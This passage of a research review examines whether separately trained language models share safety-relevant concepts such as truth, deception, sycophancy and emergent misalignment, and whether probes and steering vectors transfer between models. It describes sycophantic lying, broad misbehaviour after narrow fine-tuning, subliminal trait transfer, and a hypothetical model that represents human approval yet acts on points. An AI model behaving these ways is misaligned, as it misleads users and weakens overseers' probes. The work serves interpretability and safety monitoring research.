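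Training a second set of pairs on identical samples and comparing them with the pairs trained on separate samples would indicate how much of a representation depends on the particular text a model has read. If limited capacity forces models to keep only what is common across their source, the difference between the two sets should be large in the lower left of the table and shrink towards the upper right.

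## Truth, preferences and misaligned traits: which safety-relevant concepts models share

Many safety tools detect concepts in a model's activations. A probe usually does this with a direction w in activation space. It computes the weighted sum w · h for an input with activations h, and a high score suggests that the concept is present. Researchers can translate a truth probe from one model to another with a map fitted on ordinary text, but if the two models encode truth differently, the translated probe's scores will look normal but carry little information about truth. Interpretations, such as a finding that a certain direction represents deception, will also be unreliable in the second model if it encodes the concept differently.

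Overall similarity scores are a poor guide to whether a probe trained on one model will work on another, so each concept needs to be tested separately. Two models could have a high CKA and still encode truth differently, because truth may account for a tiny share of the variance in a layer.

### Four questions to ask of a concept

Four questions help to predict whether separately trained models will share a concept:

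- Does it help to predict the training data? A model too small to store its data lowers its error most by keeping whatever predicts best.
- How often does it occur? Models agree less about rare words than about common ones.
- Do the systems' objectives give it the same weight? Two systems with different error weights keep different parts of the same source.
- Did later fine-tuning add it? Fine-tuning datasets are small and differ between developers, while the texts used in the main training run overlap heavily.

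Rough answers for four concepts would be:

| Concept | Helps predict text? | How common? | Weight in different objectives | Added by fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple factual statements | Yes | Very | Similar | No |
| What people prefer | Yes | Very | Varies with post-training | In part |
| Telling users what they want to hear | Somewhat | Less | Varies with post-training | In part |
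| Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | Only its ingredients do | Rare | Varies with the dataset | Yes |

If the questions are good ones, models should agree most about simple facts and least about misbehaviour that fine-tuning brings out.

### Why predicting text calls for truth

Tracking truth can help a model that only predicts text, even though people write plenty of falsehoods. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one reason in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Suppose 90% of statements are true in half of all texts and 10% are true in the other half. Before reading anything, a model should expect the next statement to be false half the time. After one false statement, the chance that the next is also false rises to 82%.

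The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later began to separate true from false statements along a direction. This order fits poorly with the idea that concepts appear when a model discards details, since a model must have stored where Paris is to recognise that "Paris is in Germany" is false.

### Truth directions across topics

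Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions in language models that separate true from false statements, and reported that they carry over to new topics and to negated sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain this. In one test, the training statements were claims about which country a city is in, along with their negations, and the test statements were negated claims about what Spanish words mean. A classifier that used only the wording scored 50%, which is chance, while the original probes had scored 96% and 99% on two sizes of Llama 2. But probes trained on claims that one number is larger than another scored only 7% and 55% on claims that one is smaller. The probe that scored 7% did far worse than guessing, so it had probably learned something about the order of the numbers.

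Such reversals partly depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they classified negated statements backwards, and they handled both kinds correctly only in the middle layers. Truth directions for arithmetic and for statements that require counting appeared in later layers and transferred less well. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports that probes mostly fail on new kinds of task, although they transfer between tasks that test recall of facts.

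These failures don't rule out a general truth direction. Suppose true and false statements about cities differ along one direction that works for every topic and another that works only for cities. A probe trained on cities will use both, and the second may mislead it on other topics. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one of these five types generally worked on the others, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is chance).

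The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. The researchers collected these by having the model answer science questions, then asking again while posing as an expert who believed a different answer. They counted a lie when the model switched to the supposed expert's answer. A probe trained on all the data did well on everything, including these lies. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar benefit for probes that detect correct answers. Training on several datasets raised their scores on new datasets by 23 to 42 points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points in the older GPT-2 models.

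Post-training seems to have made Llama models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Before post-training, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter models. Afterward, they scored 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one. So the later training objective changed how the models relate a safety-relevant concept to similar ones, even though their size stayed the same. A truth probe validated on plain facts could therefore miss sycophantic lies, which matter most to a chatbot's users.

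### Carrying a truth probe into another model

Transfer is easiest between models with a common origin. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on the original Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 models from a fine-tuning study of Qwen3-32B. Its AUROC on new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. The coordinates don't match between models with different origins. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) examined attention heads whose output reflects whether an answer fits its context. Rotating the coordinates of Vicuna-7B to match those of Mistral-7B improved transfer, though not to the level found within a family.

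A translation between models has to treat probes and interventions differently. In the first section's example, network C's first activation is ten times network A's. A probe that multiplies this activation by 1 in A must multiply it by 0.1 in C to give the same score. A steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, must add 10 to this activation in C for every 1 it adds in A.

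In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) applied these two rules to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted linear maps between the models on 12,800 pieces of neutral text, without concept labels, then used the maps to translate directions for truth and positive sentiment. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Translated steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

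The contrast between probes and steering is less certain than these figures suggest. The target's own probes were nearly perfect, which compresses differences near the top of the scale. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in nine cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

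Still, a linear map fitted without truth labels preserved most of a truth probe's performance when the probe was transferred between models from three companies. This is good evidence that the models share the concept of truth, at least for the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The evidence for a shared concept of deception is weaker. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe transfers between model families, but the result is less robust when honest and deceptive texts have the same length.

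### Information that a model holds but barely uses

The best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best one for changing it, even within a single model. Suppose two neurons each have an average activation 2 units higher for true statements than for false ones. Within each group, the first neuron has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1. If the neurons are independent and normally distributed within each group, the best probe gives the second neuron 16 times the weight of the first and has an AUROC of 0.93, while equal weighting reaches only 0.75. But both neurons must rise by the same amount to turn the average false activation into the average true one. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, steering along the best truth probe shifted answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between the average true and false activations, with the same side effects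 on unrelated text.

A probe can detect information that has little influence on the model's answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (May 2026) studied 16 language models. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly, then applied each probe to other models. The 800 problems covered mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% of the models' answers in the first test and 5.5% in a larger one.

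Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but don't use it much. Both parts of this conclusion need qualifying. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, and the transferred probes beat that by only about 3 percentage points (probes trained on shuffled labels scored 55%). The 1.5% figure is also limited because the 14 models in the main group had only five solved problems in common. The larger test used 224 problems that at least ten models had solved.

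Removing the signal may also be too weak a test of whether models use it. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements across topics, so erasing a few directions could leave the same information in others. A model might also give the same answers after losing the ability to judge whether they are likely to be right.

Steering gives more direct evidence of the gap. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along its general truth direction, its preference for correct over incorrect answers fell slightly, while steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth raised it slightly. The researchers suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring models but not for controlling them.

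*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), first released in August 2026, tested whether one model can use another's activations. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate activations between language models, then checked whether the translated activations for each of 20 test questions were closest to the target model's own activations for that question. For three pairs of models, they were in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% expected by chance. For a fourth pair, whose target was FLAN-T5, a model that processes text in both directions at once, the result was exactly 5%.

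Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted translated activations into the target model while it wrote, and checked whether the text resembled the original question. For one pair of models it did in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activations came from a different question. For the other two pairs it never did, although one of them had the best translation score. Even in the successful trials the resemblance was loose. For example, activations for a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle. The positive result is tentative because there were so few trials, but the failures show that matching activations can be easy to find and still have no detectable effect on what a model writes.

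### Misalignment that spreads from a narrow dataset

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets and found that the same internal direction could account for the misbehaviour in each. They computed each model's direction as the difference between its average activations for misaligned and for aligned answers. These directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from another model also reduced the second model's misbehaviour.

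This sounds like strong convergence, but the models had a lot in common. They all belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, according to Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Three of the standard datasets, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, also share a format in which a user asks for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extended the comparison to other formats:

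| Base model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

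Rewriting the same content as code removed much or all of the similarity. Correcting a model with the wrong direction can also increase its misaligned answers. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues explain the spread of misbehaviour by a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data, measured in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. On this account, the fine-tuned models agree because they inherit the original model's representation of which prompts are similar, and because their datasets occupy the same region of it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment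 Models Share a Circuit?*, found that three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B relied on some of the same attention heads. Those versions also started from the same model, and were fine-tuned on three advice datasets. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads readily to new topics but much less to new kinds of task.

Syed tested whether models from different families share the misalignment direction by fine-tuning small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same insecure code. The test measured misalignment narrowly, by counting stray code in answers to 115 questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed stray code from 21–51 answers, and in three of the four models, random directions of the same size did almost nothing. Directions translated from another family removed stray code from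 13–46 answers in six of twelve pairings, but random directions worked about as well in those pairings. The effect of a translated direction is therefore not evidence that the two models share the concept.

Comparing against random vectors also matters for other claims of transfer. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that linear maps can carry steering vectors for many concepts between models, even from smaller models to larger ones. Its main comparison was with models that received no intervention, so it is unclear how much effect random vectors would have had.

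Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the agreement between fully fine-tuned models. Syed's dataset had about 6,000 examples. If each example held 300 tokens, with 3 bits of information per token, the dataset would contain 5.4 million bits. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, about 1.5 million parameters could store that much, and the smallest of the four models has a billion parameters.

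However, many of these studies used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Soligo and colleagues used its most restricted form, in which each add-on can change a layer's output along only one direction. Two such add-ons have little room to differ, so this limit on capacity may have contributed to the similarity the researchers found. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with and without the restriction would test whether it did.

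### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it became more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the effect as reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also present in Qwen2.5-7B.

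*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the attempts mostly failed when teacher and student were different models. Researchers have proposed several explanations, one of which is that different models link the same concept to different numbers. A student presumably has a concept of cats whether or not it is the same model as its teacher. But suppose that in one model, the change that makes "cat" more likely also makes 845 slightly more likely. Training a copy of that model on sequences rich in 845 could then make "cat" more likely too. A model from another training run might have linked 845 to owls instead.

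Superposition could easily link unrelated features, since which ones overlap can be a matter of chance, like the order of features around the pentagon. Such a link doesn't help to predict text, so nothing leads separate training runs to the same one.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) supports the view that much of the signal lies in how often the teacher produces each number. The researchers replaced each number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to begin with, which destroyed any pattern within a sequence. Across four traits and three versions of the small model Pythia-160M, 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models remained.

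*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can become more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a 2026 study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary prose carried a trait between different architectures. This fits the other results, since models share the associations of words much more than those of arbitrary numbers. Using a teacher from a different model family is therefore only a partial protection. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the fine-tuning method. If so, the effect may have little relevance to models that developers train in full.

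### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis as a general reason to expect shared concepts. Under this hypothesis, a small number of variables can summarise the world well, and many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same ones, including those behind familiar human concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one system can guarantee that its concepts translate into another's.

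A latent is a variable that a system infers rather than observes. It is natural with respect to several observations if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, the observations carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: each observation on its own is enough to determine the latent.

Suppose one photograph shows the front of a bicycle and another shows the back, and both show its colour. The front photograph also shows whether it has a bell, and the back one whether it has a rack. If the bell, rack and colour are unrelated to one another, the colour is a natural latent, because either photograph reveals it and it is all they have in common. A coin's exact bias meets only the second condition. It accounts for everything that two batches of 1,000 flips have in common, but neither batch reveals it exactly.

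Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the photographs, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. For example, if Alice uses the colour, Bob might use "red with a bell", which determines the colour. But Bob can't work out Alice's latent if she uses "red with a bell" and he uses only the colour, because the colour doesn't tell him whether there is a bell. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

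A natural latent is the least information that mediates between the observations, which connects the hypothesis with compression. Someone who sees the front photograph and has to predict the back one needs to remember only the colour, so a tight memory limit would lead both Alice and Bob to forget the bell. But if the frame and the tyres had separate colours and each person could remember only one, Alice and Bob might remember different ones. The result also covers only the information in the latents, not its format, so Bob's latent might determine Alice's through a complicated function that no linear probe could compute.

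The theorem doesn't establish how many important concepts are natural latents. It also assumes that both systems make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observations, which separately trained models do only roughly. Whether a statement is true is plausibly a natural latent, because many independent texts can reveal it, while an accidental link between cats and the number 845 clearly isn't.

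Critics object that today's models would agree even if reality had no natural categories, because people produced all their data. For example, engineers chose the resolution of satellite images, and medical scans come with diagnoses from human medicine. More such data gives a fuller picture of the world as people measure it. Critics also note that temperature, a favourite example of a natural latent, corresponds to different microscopic quantities in a gas, a solid and radiation.

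This objection is strong against claims about reality itself, but it matters less for moving a probe between two language models, because shared human data are enough for that. It would matter for a system that learned mainly from its own experiments or from instruments that people don't use, since its concepts might have no counterpart in a model trained on human text.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a different problem, which applies even to models trained on the same data. If an activation appears for dogs and also for horses in poor light, its correlation with dogs doesn't settle whether it represents dogs or things that look like dogs. They argue that its meaning depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A direction that separates true from false statements might represent truth, or what most authors would say. Two models could share the second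 concept perfectly, and a probe meant to detect truth would then fail in both on the same widespread misconceptions.

### Having a concept of human values and acting on it

Some researchers hope that a model which predicts people well will develop a concept of human values as a by-product, and that developers could then direct the model towards it. The first part is plausible because values help explain what people write and come up constantly. *Learning is Forgetting* also found information about human preferences in the activations of 47 models. Models may well share much of this concept, although post-training on different ratings would make their versions diverge.

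A model can represent human values without being guided by them. Suppose a model estimates both how much people would approve of an action and how many points the action would earn, but always chooses the one that earns the most points. A probe could read the approval estimate perfectly, yet changing that estimate would not change what the model does. A second model could have an identical estimate and choose by approval, so the two would share a representation of human values and differ only in how they use it.

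Sycophantic lying is a modest real example of a model giving a user the wrong answer even though its activations distinguish lies from honest answers. A probe trained on such lies could tell them apart from honest answers in the same Llama model that produced them, with an AUROC above 0.95. To learn whether a model acts on a concept, researchers have to change the concept's representation inside the model and check whether its choices change more than they do after random changes of the same size. They would have to do this separately for each model, because models that share a representation may use it differently.
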